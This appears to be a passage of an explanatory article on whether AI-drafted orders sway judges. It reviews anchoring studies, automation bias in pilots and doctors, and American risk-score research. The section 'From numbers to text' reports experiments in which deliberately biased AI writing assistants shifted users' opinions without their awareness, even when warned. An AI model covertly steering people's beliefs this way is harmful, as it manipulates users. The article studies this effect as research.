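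Researchers have also become more cautious about anchoring in general. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 results, still finds a large average effect after correcting for publication bias, but the effect shrinks or disappears when the anchor is random or people have an incentive to be accurate. *Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2020) reviews 53 studies of the prices people would pay or accept for goods. It notes that effects were strong and consistent in early experiments but weaker and less consistent in later ones. Both reviews suggest giving the dice experiments less weight, but they cast less doubt on the claim that a plausible figure from a plausible source influences judges.

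There is a little evidence from real cases. Rachlinski and colleagues cite a study of Maryland trial judges in which mistakes on sentencing forms produced wrong recommendations, and the judges' sentences shifted with them. Of all the work on anchoring, this study comes closest to the review of an AI draft, because real judges had a real defendant, a file and a document that proposed the wrong answer. But they also had good reason to trust the form, so their sentences may reflect trust in the source as much as anchoring. Judges also see risk scores in real cases, and *Man and machine* finds that these scores have had at most modest effects on decisions.

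### What an anchor does to a judge's thinking

Insufficient adjustment is the older explanation of anchoring. A judge who hears "$10 million" decides that it is too high and works downwards until she reaches a figure she can accept. She would accept a range of figures, and she stops near the top of it because she started above it. If she had started at $150,000, she would have stopped near the bottom. A judge who edits an AI draft may do something similar if she changes sentences only until the order is acceptable, then signs an order she would not have written. Bystranowski and colleagues report that few researchers now favour this explanation for numerical anchoring, and *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* reports no evidence that people adjust in one direction from an anchor.

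In selective recall, by contrast, a judge asks whether 34 months could be the right sentence and looks for facts that would justify it, such as planning or an earlier offence. Even if she decides that 34 months is too harsh, those facts are still in her mind when she chooses her own figure, while facts that favour the defendant are harder to recall because she has not been looking for them. The fourth experiment in *Playing dice with criminal sentences* supports this account, as incriminating arguments came to mind more readily after a high demand than after a low one.

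A third explanation is that an anchor changes only how people use the scale. Shane Frederick and Daniel Mochon found in 2012 that people who had just estimated a raccoon's weight gave a lower weight in pounds for a giraffe. Their estimates of the giraffe's height and of how many grand pianos would balance it did not change. Estimating the raccoon's weight seems to have changed how heavy a pound felt to them without changing their idea of the giraffe's size.

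The effect of an AI draft on a judge depends largely on which explanation of anchoring is right. If anchors only distort scales, a draft that grants an injunction should not anchor the judge, since granting and denying are not points on a scale. Rachlinski and colleagues think scale distortion best fits their own results, so the leading experiments on judges may be weaker evidence about prose drafts than they first appear. If anchors work through selective recall, a draft should be a strong anchor, since it already contains the supporting facts. The pooled results don't settle which explanation is right. Scale distortion predicts weaker anchoring when the answer must fall within fixed limits, but Bystranowski and colleagues found no consistent sign of that. Selective recall predicts stronger anchoring when people must first compare their answer with the anchor, but the pooled results showed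 no reliable difference.

### From numbers to text

Some experiments outside the law have used text as the starting point. Maurice Jakesch asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Some used an AI assistant that suggested words as they typed, which Jakesch had biased for or against social media. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) reports that, compared with people who wrote without AI, those with a biased assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph that agreed with it and significantly more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion.

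A larger study followed, first as a preprint and then in the journal *Science Advances* in March 2026. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci and colleagues report two experiments with 2,582 people. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to select favourable results later. Participants wrote about questions such as the death penalty, standardised testing and whether people convicted of felonies should vote, while an assistant offered biased completions. In a survey afterwards, their attitudes had moved towards the assistant's position. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Science News that few people realise a chatbot is pushing them to think in a certain way (*AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*).

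The evidence on warnings is mixed. *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*, from Digital Watch, reports that the researchers told some participants about the bias before they wrote and others afterwards, and that neither warning prevented the shift. Rachlinski and colleagues also note studies in which warning people about anchors did little. These findings raise doubts about the EU AI Act's reliance on overseers' awareness of automation bias. However, Bystranowski and colleagues cite one legal experiment in which teaching people about anchoring seemed to reduce it.

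The participants were members of the public giving opinions on broad questions, with no case file to consult, no parties to answer and no appeals court to review their decisions. A judge may also find it easier to resist a suggestion about whether the state's brief cites the right statute than one about whether the death penalty is wrong. Participants were surveyed immediately after writing, so the results cannot establish whether a change in attitude would last until a judge's next case.

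Digital Watch reports that autocomplete suggestions shifted participants' views more than prewritten arguments for the same side did. The proposed reason is that people who accept a completion are in effect writing the biased view themselves, and people tend to come to believe what they write. A judge who writes an order in software that completes her sentences is more like the participants who received suggestions, while a judge who receives a finished draft is more like those who read the prewritten arguments. Autocomplete may therefore influence judges more than AI drafts do, which matters for courts that forbid drafts but allow autocomplete.

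That comparison concerns beliefs, but a judge can sign a finished draft without changing her beliefs. She may think the question is close, find the draft's answer defensible, and let it stand. The writing experiments did not measure this kind of acceptance, which could be more common than a change of belief when dockets are crowded.

### When moving towards a draft is reasonable

Defenders of AI drafts can reasonably object that a competent draft, unlike a throw of the dice, carries information about the case. If the draft is based on the case file and the tool is usually right, a judge who moves towards its answer may be learning from it.

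Suppose the judge with the state-law case has read the papers and thinks there is a 60% chance that she should deny the request. The AI draft grants it. If the tool is right in 90% of cases like this one, and its mistakes are unrelated to hers, the odds that granting is correct become:

(0.4 × 0.9) : (0.6 × 0.1) = 0.36 : 0.06 = 6 : 1

She ought to change her mind. If the tool is right in only 60% of such cases, the same calculation gives even odds, and she ought to be undecided. Moving towards a draft is therefore a bias only to the extent that the movement exceeds what the draft's reliability justifies. She seldom knows how reliable the tool is on cases like hers. If hers is a contested injunction, she would learn little from an average that includes hundreds of routine motions.

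Rachlinski and colleagues concede much of this about their own work. Judges might have taken the frivolous motion as a sign that the defendant thought the case was worth little. A settlement demand is evidence of what a claim is worth, even though the law excludes it. The same problem appears in their study of Canadian judges, who all know that Canada limits damages for pain and suffering. When the defendant reminded the judges of the limit, then $332,236, the median award was $100,000, compared with $45,000 without the reminder. When the reminder wasn't attributed to either party, the median was $60,000, compared with $55,000 without it. The judges may have reasonably inferred that a defendant who brings up the limit is afraid of reaching it.

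But these groups had only 15 to 26 judges each. The three groups that received no reminder read about the same injury and gave medians of $45,000, $55,000 and $87,500, so chance alone can produce large gaps. The New York judges' median rose from $100,000 to $250,000 when the materials mentioned a cap that both parties had agreed applied.

If anchors worked only by conveying information, irrelevant ones should have almost no effect. Bystranowski and colleagues found an effect of 0.52 for irrelevant anchors and 0.59 for relevant ones, but they counted legally inadmissible numbers as irrelevant, and some of those, such as settlement demands, are informative. The studies of sentencing order and dice are better evidence that information isn't the whole explanation, because judges had no sensible inference to draw, though the effects were uneven or came from small samples. Judges probably do respond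 to uninformative starting points, but less than the best-known figures suggest.

Research by Valerie Hans and Valerie Reyna, as described on The Volokh Conspiracy, suggests that meaningful, reasonable anchors influence people more than misleading, unreasonable ones. An AI draft almost always looks reasonable, even when it is wrong, so it may influence judges more than an absurd number would.

The objection is also about accuracy, but accuracy is not the only concern of Quebec's chief judges. The judge who follows the six-to-one odds will probably reach the right result more often. But because the tool has a good record, she will sign reasons that she found less convincing than those on the other side. The state's lawyers can challenge the reasons in the order, but not the record that persuaded her, because the order will not mention it.

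### An experiment that could separate the two

To test whether starting points move judges, a researcher would have to change a judge's starting point without changing what she knows about the case. Every judge would get the same file on an evenly balanced request for an injunction. An AI tool would write two equally good draft orders, one granting the request and one denying it, and the researcher would toss a coin in front of each judge to decide which she received. The judge would then know that her draft's outcome is not evidence of the right answer.

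A judge could still learn something from the draft if it contained an argument she had not seen. The briefs would therefore have to include every fact and argument used in either draft, and the researcher would have to check that the judges had read the briefs before opening the draft. If judges given the draft that grants the request then granted it more often than judges given the draft that denies it, neither the tool's reliability nor its arguments could explain the difference.

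Another group would receive a draft whose outcome the tool had chosen, along with the tool's true success rate on comparable cases. Any extra movement in that group would come from treating the outcome as evidence, and the researcher could compare it with the movement that the success rate justifies. A group with no draft would show how judges decide the case on their own. Because either ruling is defensible on a balanced request, the researcher could repeat the test on cases with a clear right answer to see whether the drafts also cause errors.

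The researcher should compare the issues discussed in the signed orders, as well as the outcomes, with those in orders from judges who had no draft. A judge might rule exactly as she would have done alone and still discuss only the arguments in her draft.

The main obstacle is finding enough judges. If the two coin-toss groups differed by 15 percentage points in how often they granted the request, the experiment would need about 170 judges in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. Four such groups would require about 680 judges, somewhat more than the roughly 600 Rachlinski and colleagues tested across four studies at conferences in three countries.

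## Do experts catch wrong advice from a machine?

Experts often follow wrong advice from a machine, even when they can see the evidence against it. The first research on automation bias studied people who had some reason to trust a machine and had instruments beside it that showed when it was wrong.

### A computer that was usually right

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), 80 students worked at a simulated flight display. They used a joystick to keep an aircraft symbol on a moving target, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half of them also had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers told these students that the gauges were always accurate but that the aid could be wrong.

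Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a false instruction on another six. Students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events, while students without it missed 3% of them, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). The difference of 38 percentage points reflects over-reliance on the aid, in the form of omission errors. When the aid gave a false instruction, students followed it about 65% of the time, a commission error that checking the gauges or the map would have prevented.

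Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA on what appears to be the same experiment, gives fuller figures. Of the 88 events that the aid handled correctly, students with the aid responded correctly to 83 and students without it to 72. This gain outweighed the losses, so the aided group did better overall, by 89 events to 84. The students guessed that the aid was right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, but underestimating it evidently did little to protect them from its mistakes. Students who felt that the aid let them offload responsibility for watching the display made more errors of both kinds.

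Professional pilots did little better in a flight simulation that Aviation Today also describes. The warning system falsely indicated an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm a fire, but virtually all the pilots shut down an engine. On a questionnaire afterwards, they said the warning alone would not justify doing so.

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in *Automation Bias* that pilots explaining their decisions tended to remember expected signals that had not appeared. A judge could similarly be sincere but wrong in recalling that she checked a draft against the record.

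In another of Skitka's experiments, 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs, and the pairs did no better on either kind of error. The second student in each pair also had 75 multiplication problems to solve and so wasn't a full-time observer, but a law clerk who checks a draft has other work too.

### Why attention drifts from a reliable system

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed this research and explained the findings mainly in terms of attention. Complacency here means watching a machine less closely than one should. They found that it appears when people divide their attention between the machine and other tasks, that it affects experts as well as beginners, and that simple practice does not eliminate it. They regard complacency and automation bias as overlapping results of the same problem.

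Someone with several things to watch has to neglect one of them, and it is sensible to neglect a system that is nearly always right. Each check that confirms the machine's output takes time and finds no error, so she checks a little less often. Eventually the machine makes a mistake while she is looking elsewhere. The students' results fit this account only partly. The students missed events on the gauges and the map, but their joystick control did not measurably improve, so it is unclear where their attention went.

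*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes a weak form of the bias, in which people follow a machine without consulting readily available contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which they know of the evidence and follow the machine anyway. A judge who never opens a precedent cited in an AI draft shows the weak form. She would show the strong form if she read the precedent, saw that it contradicted the draft, and signed anyway. This seems unlikely when the contradiction is plain, but more plausible when the precedent is long and somewhat ambiguous. Many review failures probably fall between the two forms, such as when a judge opens the case, finds the quoted sentence, and stops reading before the paragraph that limits it.

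### Doctors with right and wrong advice

Doctors, like judges, study a file and reach a conclusion, and researchers often know what the right conclusion was. In 2012, Kate Goddard, Abdul Roudsari and Jeremy Wyatt reviewed 74 studies of automation bias from medicine and other fields. They proposed counting the cases in which people switched from a right answer to a wrong one after seeing wrong advice. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) report in *Stuck on Suggestions* that this happened in 6% to 11% of cases across several medical specialties.

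Rosbach and colleagues used the same count in an experiment with 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years' experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later they judged the same images again, with an AI tool's estimate on the screen. Without time pressure, their mean error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 with the tool's estimates.

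Certain genetic tests require a minimum share of tumour cells, which the researchers set at 25%. In 560 aided readings, the experts moved their estimates across this threshold to agree with the tool 67 times. The tool was right in 29 of these cases and wrong in 38, so by this measure following it did slightly more harm than good, even though the estimates became more accurate on average.

Those 38 harmful switches are about 7% of all readings, but that total includes every reading in which the tool was right and could not have misled anyone. If the tool had been on the wrong side of the line in a fifth of the readings, 38 would be about a third of them. Some experts would probably have crossed the line the second time even without the tool, because estimates made by eye are rough. No group repeated the task without it, so the number is unknown.

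For half of the images, the experts worked against a 10-second countdown. It did not make harmful switches more common, as there were 19 with the countdown and 19 without it. The resulting errors were larger under time pressure (28 points on average, compared with 19), but with so few cases the difference could easily be chance. The clearer effect was on how much the tool counted. The researchers fitted an equation of this kind to the answers:

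final estimate ≈ *a* × (expert's own first estimate) + *b* × (tool's estimate)

Without the countdown, *a* was 0.57 and *b* was 0.41. With it, they were 0.50 and 0.48. Giving a tool nearly half the weight can be sensible if the tool is about as accurate as the expert. But the experts also moved towards the tool, though less far, when its estimates were poor.

More experienced experts relied less on the tool. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the tool) to 1 (adopting its answer), reliance fell by 0.06 with each step up through four bands of experience, or about 0.18 from the least experienced to the most. The experts were more confident in their answers when they had the tool, and those who were most confident with it tended to rely on it most.

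The effects look much larger when researchers count only cases with wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product, but that the researchers had prepared. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings with right suggestions | Correct ratings with wrong suggestions | Difference |
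|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

When the suggestions were right, the three groups of radiologists performed almost equally well. Experience made a clear difference only when the suggestion was wrong, and even then the most experienced radiologists misjudged more than half of the mammograms. A court that compared senior and junior judges on drafts that happened to be sound might wrongly conclude that seniority made no difference to review.

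The last column does not isolate over-reliance, because it compares results after wrong advice with results after right advice, rather than with results after no advice. Sánchez also points out that the tool was wrong far more often than tools in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the ratings. The radiologists might have been more careful if the stakes had been higher, and less careful if the tool had been wrong less often.

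Advice from a language model resembles an AI draft more closely, because it comes as prose with reasons. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial from 2025 in which 44 physicians with 20 hours of AI training worked through six written cases. They could consult a model's suggestions when they wished. One group saw unaltered suggestions. For the other group, the researchers planted clinically significant errors in the suggestions for three cases. Sánchez reports that the physicians who received the planted errors reasoned less accurately. Neither group worked without AI, so the gap between them combines the harm from wrong advice with any help the other group got from correct advice. The trial also cannot show whether the training reduced the harm, because every participant had taken it.

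Doctors seem to show similar deference to human experts. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether it was attributed to an AI system or a human expert. If judges respond the same way, much of what people call automation bias in court may be a general habit of accepting competent-looking advice, and a judge who believes her clerk wrote the draft will not check it any better than if she believed an AI wrote it.

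An AI draft that omits an argument is much like a screening tool that fails to mark a cancer. Sánchez describes a study in which ten breast-screening readers in the UK's National Health Service examined 60 mammography cases with and without AI prompts. For the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the tool and 39% with it. Because the same readers examined the same cases both ways, the difference of 32 percentage points is a proper measure of over-reliance. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included an unusual number of AI errors. Still, the readers could see the whole image throughout, just as a judge has the briefs.

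### When the tool gets better

A more accurate tool can make its reviewer worse at catching errors. Suppose a judge needs an hour to check each AI draft properly. If 10% of the drafts contain a material error, she finds one for every ten hours of checking. If a better tool cuts the rate to 1%, she finds one every 100 hours. It would be harsh to call her lazy if she started to skim, particularly when checking takes time away from hearings.

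Her own experience will also tend to mislead her about the risk. Say the tool makes a material error in 2% of drafts and she notices half of them, so that she notices one in 1% of drafts. The probability that she notices nothing in her first 30 drafts is then:

0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74

About three in four such judges would find no errors in their first 30 drafts. They would naturally take this as evidence about the tool, but it partly reflects their own checking, because missing more errors makes the tool look better.

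Reviewers may also lose practice. Sánchez found only one study that tested this directly, of 19 experienced doctors who perform colonoscopies at four Polish centres. In procedures done without AI, the doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, 28.4% of the time in the three months before the centres introduced an AI detection tool and 22.4% of the time in the three months after. A change in the mix of patients could account for some or all of the drop, and nobody has shown that the drop lasts. But the worry applies at least as strongly to judges. A judge notices that a draft skips a step because she has often written that step herself, and a judge appointed after AI drafts became routine might never have done so.

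A more accurate tool can still leave litigants better off, even if judges catch a smaller share of its errors. If 100 of every 1,000 drafts contain an error and judges catch 60% of them, 40 errors get through. If a better tool reduces the number of drafts with an error to 10 and judges catch only 20% of them, eight get through, one-fifth as many.

The best medical evidence points in this hopeful direction. In a Swedish trial that Sánchez describes, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to standard breast screening, in which two readers examine each image, or to screening with AI support. AI support raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per thousand women and cut the reading workload by 44%. The researchers then counted the cancers that appeared between screening rounds, which would have revealed mistakes that both the readers and the tool had made. There were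 1.55 per thousand women with AI support and 1.76 without it, so the lighter workload had not led to more missed cancers. The trial was far larger and more realistic than any of the studies that found harm, and it had the advantage that missed cancers eventually become apparent.

### Experts who ignore good advice

Some experts may also reject correct advice from a machine. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases. Half of the physicians used GPT-4, which newer models have since surpassed. Sánchez reports that the physicians' median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 92%. The researchers suggested that some physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions, and that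 others may have written poor prompts, but they did not test either explanation.

The pathology experts showed some algorithm aversion, which is reluctance to use a machine's advice. Rosbach and colleagues concluded that the experts seemed reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their own first estimates, whether or not the tool was right. Other research has found the reverse, called algorithm appreciation. In one study that Rosbach and colleagues cite, people gave an algorithm's advice a weight of about 0.45, compared with the 0.30 or so that people typically give to advice from others.

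An invented precedent is likely to trigger aversion, because no competent clerk would produce one. A judge who finds one may throw out the whole draft, including a sound analysis of a point that she then gets wrong herself. Or she may become suspicious only of citations and go on trusting the procedural history. Aversion raises the catch rate in a trivial sense, since a judge who rejects every draft lets no errors through, but it doesn't make her better at telling a good draft from a bad one.

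Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc looked for automation bias in public administration and did not find it. In three experiments in the Netherlands, they gave participants a prediction along with signs from other sources that it might be wrong. Some participants believed that the prediction came from an algorithm, others that it came from a human expert. They followed the algorithm no more readily than the expert. In the second experiment, members of the public followed advice more readily when it matched a group stereotype, whether they believed it came from an algorithm or an expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence.

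Their third experiment used civil servants and found neither automation bias nor selective adherence, so the best-known evidence for selective adherence comes from ordinary citizens. The experiment took place shortly after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm in handling childcare benefits. The researchers suspect that the scandal had put officials on their guard, so the officials' behaviour may not be typical. Also, because the test compares advice from an algorithm with advice from a human expert, people who accept too much bad advice from both would show no automation bias.

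Selective adherence could still matter a great deal in court, because it would turn random errors in a tool's drafts into one-sided errors in rulings. Suppose a tool produces 100 wrong drafts in eviction cases, half favouring the landlord and half the tenant. A judge who tends to believe landlords catches 80% of the errors that favour tenants, because those drafts seem odd to her, but only 20% of the errors that favour landlords. She catches 50% of the errors overall, but 10 landlords and 40 tenants lose cases they should have won. Her record would not suggest that she defers to the tool, and she would see herself as regularly rejecting bad drafts.

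### How far this applies to judges

The conditions that produce complacency are common in busy courts. Judges have crowded dockets, a tool that is mostly right, and other tasks where neglect has consequences sooner than leaving a brief unread. No study described here tested judges, though, and they have some protections that radiologists lack. They usually have more than ten seconds to review a draft, and they must give public reasons for their decisions. In most contested cases, a lawyer on the losing side will check those reasons for mistakes, but only after the judge has signed.

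Sánchez hypothesizes that AI helped with screening but not with difficult diagnoses because its screening output was easier to check. A doctor can easily inspect a spot that an AI tool marks on an image, but checking a diagnosis written in fluent prose takes much the same reasoning as reaching it. This suggests that a judge would review the citations in an AI draft more effectively than its conclusion about whether the harm to the plaintiffs outweighs the state's interest.

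The largest difference is that judges get less feedback on their mistakes. A pilot who shuts down a healthy engine finds out soon after landing. A trial judge learns of an error only if somebody notices it, can afford to appeal, and persuades the appeals court to address it. If the draft left out an argument and the losing side doesn't pursue it, she may never learn of the omission.

Even frequent use may not reveal a fault whose effects are spread across many users. Sánchez describes a commercial tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hundreds of American hospitals adopted before anyone had evaluated it independently. Researchers then checked it against 38,455 hospital stays and found that it had missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases. Doctors had not recognised this because each saw the alerts one patient at a time. Judges could similarly fail to notice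 that a drafting tool regularly understated one kind of defence, because each would take the problem for a quirk of the case in front of her.

Many legal questions have no agreed answer, so no one could draw up a table like the radiologists' for close calls on whether to grant an injunction. The pathologists' equation is easier to apply to judges, because it measures how far people moved towards the tool's answer, whether or not that answer was right. Researchers could estimate something similar for judges on questions of degree, such as the length of a sentence or the size of an award, and courts' experience with risk scores already gives some idea of how far judges move. But researchers could not learn from such an estimate how far judges ought to move. Where two careful judges might differ, a judge who adopts the draft's answer has made no error that an appeals court would correct, even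 if she would have decided the other way without the draft.

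## Do judges follow risk scores?

American courts have used risk scores for decades, which gives researchers their longest record of real judges receiving machine advice. Judges often disregard the scores, so they do not automatically defer to machines. But in Kentucky, where judges already had a score, adding a recommendation to it changed many decisions, even though judges could reject the recommendation with a few words.

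### From a score to a recommendation

Kentucky has scored defendants before trial since 1976. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reproduces the version that took effect in March 2011, which has twelve yes-or-no questions worth up to 24 points. A defendant charged with a new offence while another case is pending gets seven points. Earlier misdemeanour convictions, a history of drug or alcohol abuse and the lack of a verified local address add two points each. A defendant with all four has 13 points, which counts as moderate risk. If he also can't show that he has enough money to live on, one more point makes him high risk. The score only ranks defendants, and the legislature decided which of them judges should release. From June 2011, a new law recommended that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money bail, a deposit that a defendant must pay to leave jail.

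The legislature made a political choice about where to draw that line. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, reports that 90% of cases fell on the lenient side of the line, although judges had been granting release without money bail in only 32% of cases. To match what judges were already doing, the legislature would have had to recommend leniency only for scores below 4, instead of below 14. A judge who rejected the recommendation was therefore often disagreeing with the legislature about how much risk to accept, and could do so while accepting the risk assessment as accurate.

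### What Kentucky's recommendation changed

Courts usually introduce a score and a recommendation together, so it's hard to tell which one affected judges. In Kentucky, judges could already hear a defendant's risk level before a change in the law added a recommendation, and the formula for the risk level stayed the same afterwards. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, used this to separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the score in about 131,000 cases. A court officer phoned the judge, described the defendant and the alleged offence, and got a decision within a few minutes. The judge could depart from the recommendation by giving the officer a reason as brief as "flight risk".

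After the law took effect, the rate of release without money bail among low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by 15 percentage points relative to high-risk defendants, for whom there was no recommendation. This was an increase of about half from a baseline of 31%. Some of the increase may have had another cause. The law also required officers to report the risk level in every call, which had been optional, so some judges may have been responding to a score they had not previously asked for.

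To isolate the effect of the recommendation, Albright compared defendants who scored just below 14 with those who scored 14 or just above. Their underlying risk was nearly the same, but after June 2011 only the lower-scoring group came with a recommendation of leniency. Scoring below 14 then made lenient bail 12.7 percentage points more likely. Before the law, the difference was already 6.5 points, because judges heard "moderate" instead of "high" and because fewer defendants in the lower-scoring group had felony convictions. Subtracting that earlier difference leaves an estimated effect of 6.2 points for the recommendation.

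That still includes a little of the effect of hearing the label more often. From a second cut-off, between low and moderate risk, where the recommendation did not change, Albright estimated that judges had used the risk level in about 80% of cases before the law. The remaining 20% gives a correction:

effect of the recommendation = 6.2 − 0.20 × (effect of the label)

She estimated the effect of the label at between 0 and 8.1 percentage points, so the recommendation added between 4.6 and 6.2 points. Of defendants with a score of 14, 16% received lenient bail, so the recommendation produced a relative increase of 30% to 40%. The 50% figure in McKay's article, for defendants near the cut-off, comes from an earlier version of the study.

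Albright also looked at people arrested for misdemeanours who had a risk score of zero. They had no convictions or missed court dates, so judges could tell they were low risk without the algorithm. The share given lenient bail also rose in this group, by about 15 percentage points from 66%. New information about risk is unlikely to explain this increase.

Kentucky's judges still required money bail or refused release in roughly half of the cases where the law recommended leniency. Judges can therefore override a machine's recommendations often, meaning that they decide differently, and still be strongly influenced by them. A high override rate alone doesn't show that judges are ignoring the recommendations.

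### Cover for a decision that goes wrong

Albright's explanation concerns incentives. If a judge releases a defendant who then commits a crime, everyone can see the mistake. If she jails someone who would have behaved perfectly well, nobody will ever know. In Albright's model, the judge requires money bail when:

(cost to her of a detention ÷ cost to her of a release that goes wrong) < (chance of misconduct if released ÷ chance that money bail leads to detention)

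In a hypothetical example, suppose a detention brings the judge 2 units of criticism and a release that goes wrong brings her 10, so the left side is 2/10, or 0.2. The defendant has a 15% chance of misconduct if released and a 60% chance of staying in jail if she requires money. The right side is 0.15/0.60, or 0.25, so she requires money. If the legislature then recommends leniency, she can point to the recommendation when a release goes wrong, and the criticism falls from 10 units to 5. The left side rises to 0.4, and she releases him.

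The judge still thinks there is a 15% chance of misconduct, so this is neither automation bias nor anchoring. She has realised, perhaps without quite admitting it, that someone else will share the blame, and training her to be more sceptical of algorithms would do little to change that.

*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) examines a risk tool that Virginia introduced for sentencing sex offenders. The state designed it so that high scores would authorise longer sentences, with no provision for shortening them. Sentences for rape nevertheless fell on average after its introduction, because judges became more lenient towards offenders with low scores. Judges told the researchers that they face worse consequences for releasing someone who reoffends than for locking up someone who would not have. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score protected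 judges from political attack, which they call the Willie Horton hypothesis, after an offender who featured in attack advertisements in the 1980s.

The Kentucky figures are consistent with the idea that recommendations give judges cover for lenient decisions, but they do not establish it. Albright tests this explanation against only one other, that recommendations merely inform judges about risk, and the evidence fits that one poorly. Other explanations would also predict more lenient bail. Judges may have taken the recommendation as a statement of what the legislature wanted and felt some duty to respect it, or it may have anchored them. Some may have preferred not to give a reason for departing from it, even a two-word one, when they had many calls to get through. A sharper test would be whether judges facing a contested election respond most strongly to a lenient recommendation, as they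 should if cover is the main cause.

### Why judges in Virginia departed from the score

Virginia introduced another tool in 2002 to help divert the least risky quarter of people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offences from jail or prison. Defendants who scored below the cut-off had a box ticked on the cover sheet of their sentencing papers, showing the judge that the tool recommended an alternative punishment. Stevenson and Doleac found that judges diverted 44% of these defendants, compared with 16% of those without a ticked box.

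The 28-point gap overstates the tool's effect, because many low-risk defendants would have received leniency anyway. In a comparison of defendants just on either side of the cut-off, the recommendation still reduced the chance of jail or prison by 6 points and shortened sentences by about 23%. But much of the agreement between judges and the tool probably arose because judges would have made the same decision without it.

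Judges' clearest reason for departing from the scores was youth. Defendants under 23 were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to be spared incarceration than older defendants with the same score and the same sentence under the state's guidelines. Age is one of the best predictors of reoffending, so young people get high risk scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for mercy. Women and unemployed defendants also received more leniency than their scores suggested. In a simulation where judges followed the tool completely, young defendants' chance of incarceration rose by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants. In practice, it rose by 4 points.

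Stevenson and Doleac also tested whether judges departed because they saw risks the tool missed. They built their own, more flexible prediction of reoffending and found no sign that judges' departures followed it. This evidence is fairly weak because their prediction also relied on recorded facts and could not include what a judge learned from watching the defendant in court. Still, the pattern for young defendants looks much more like a disagreement about the purpose of punishment than about the risk of reoffending.

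Judges could also easily depart from the tool's recommendation. Virginia requires them to justify in writing any sentence outside the guideline range, but marking a defendant as low-risk only widened that range. A judge could therefore divert the defendant or impose the ordinary sentence without explaining either choice, and many chose the ordinary sentence. In a survey of Virginia judges that Stevenson and Doleac cite, about half said they always or almost always considered the tool's results, while 38% said they relied mainly on their own experience.

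The tool influenced judges less over time. They diverted 45% to 50% of low-risk defendants in the early years and 35% to 40% later. The researchers think novelty and training may have drawn attention to the tool at first, or judges may have tried it and not found it useful. The second explanation would be understandable, since even the researchers' own model accounted for less than 3% of the variation in who reoffended. The published version of the study, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024), found no detectable gain in public safety or fall in incarceration.

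Some of these departures look like judicial independence in the data but came from prosecutors. Nearly nine in ten felony convictions in Virginia came from guilty pleas, and prosecutors often negotiated the sentence before a judge saw the case. Judges still had some influence over these sentences, because they had to approve the deals and lawyers bargained with the judge's likely reaction in mind.

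Judges' discretion benefited white defendants more than Black defendants. Among defendants without a diversion recommendation, judges were about 3 percentage points less likely to divert Black defendants than white defendants with similar scores and guideline sentences. Slides for an earlier version of Albright's Kentucky study contain a similar result. If every judge had followed the recommendation, 91.5% of Black defendants and 94.8% of white defendants would have received lenient bail. Only 36.7% and 46% did, which widened the gap from 3.3 points to 9.3. Judges also departed from the recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with identical scores. Albright's 2025 paper leaves these comparisons out of its main text, so they deserve some caution. But they resemble the selective adherence that researchers found among Dutch citizens, who followed advice more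 readily when it matched a stereotype.

### A tool that Pennsylvania's judges ignored

Judges in Pennsylvania barely used a sentencing tool meant to help them find candidates for alternatives to prison. The state's courts began to introduce it in the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic. In *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 23 judges and other court officials across the state and found that judges routinely ignored the tool. They called it "worthless" and "boring", and some did not know that their courts were supposed to be using it. An early analysis by the state's sentencing commission found that the tool had no effect.

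Distrust of algorithms was a secondary reason for not using the tool. Many judges worried about racial bias or about losing sight of the person in front of them, and one told Pruss, "I was elected to be a judge, not a robot". But even judges who described themselves as cheerleaders for risk assessment did not find this tool useful, and most wanted more data at sentencing.

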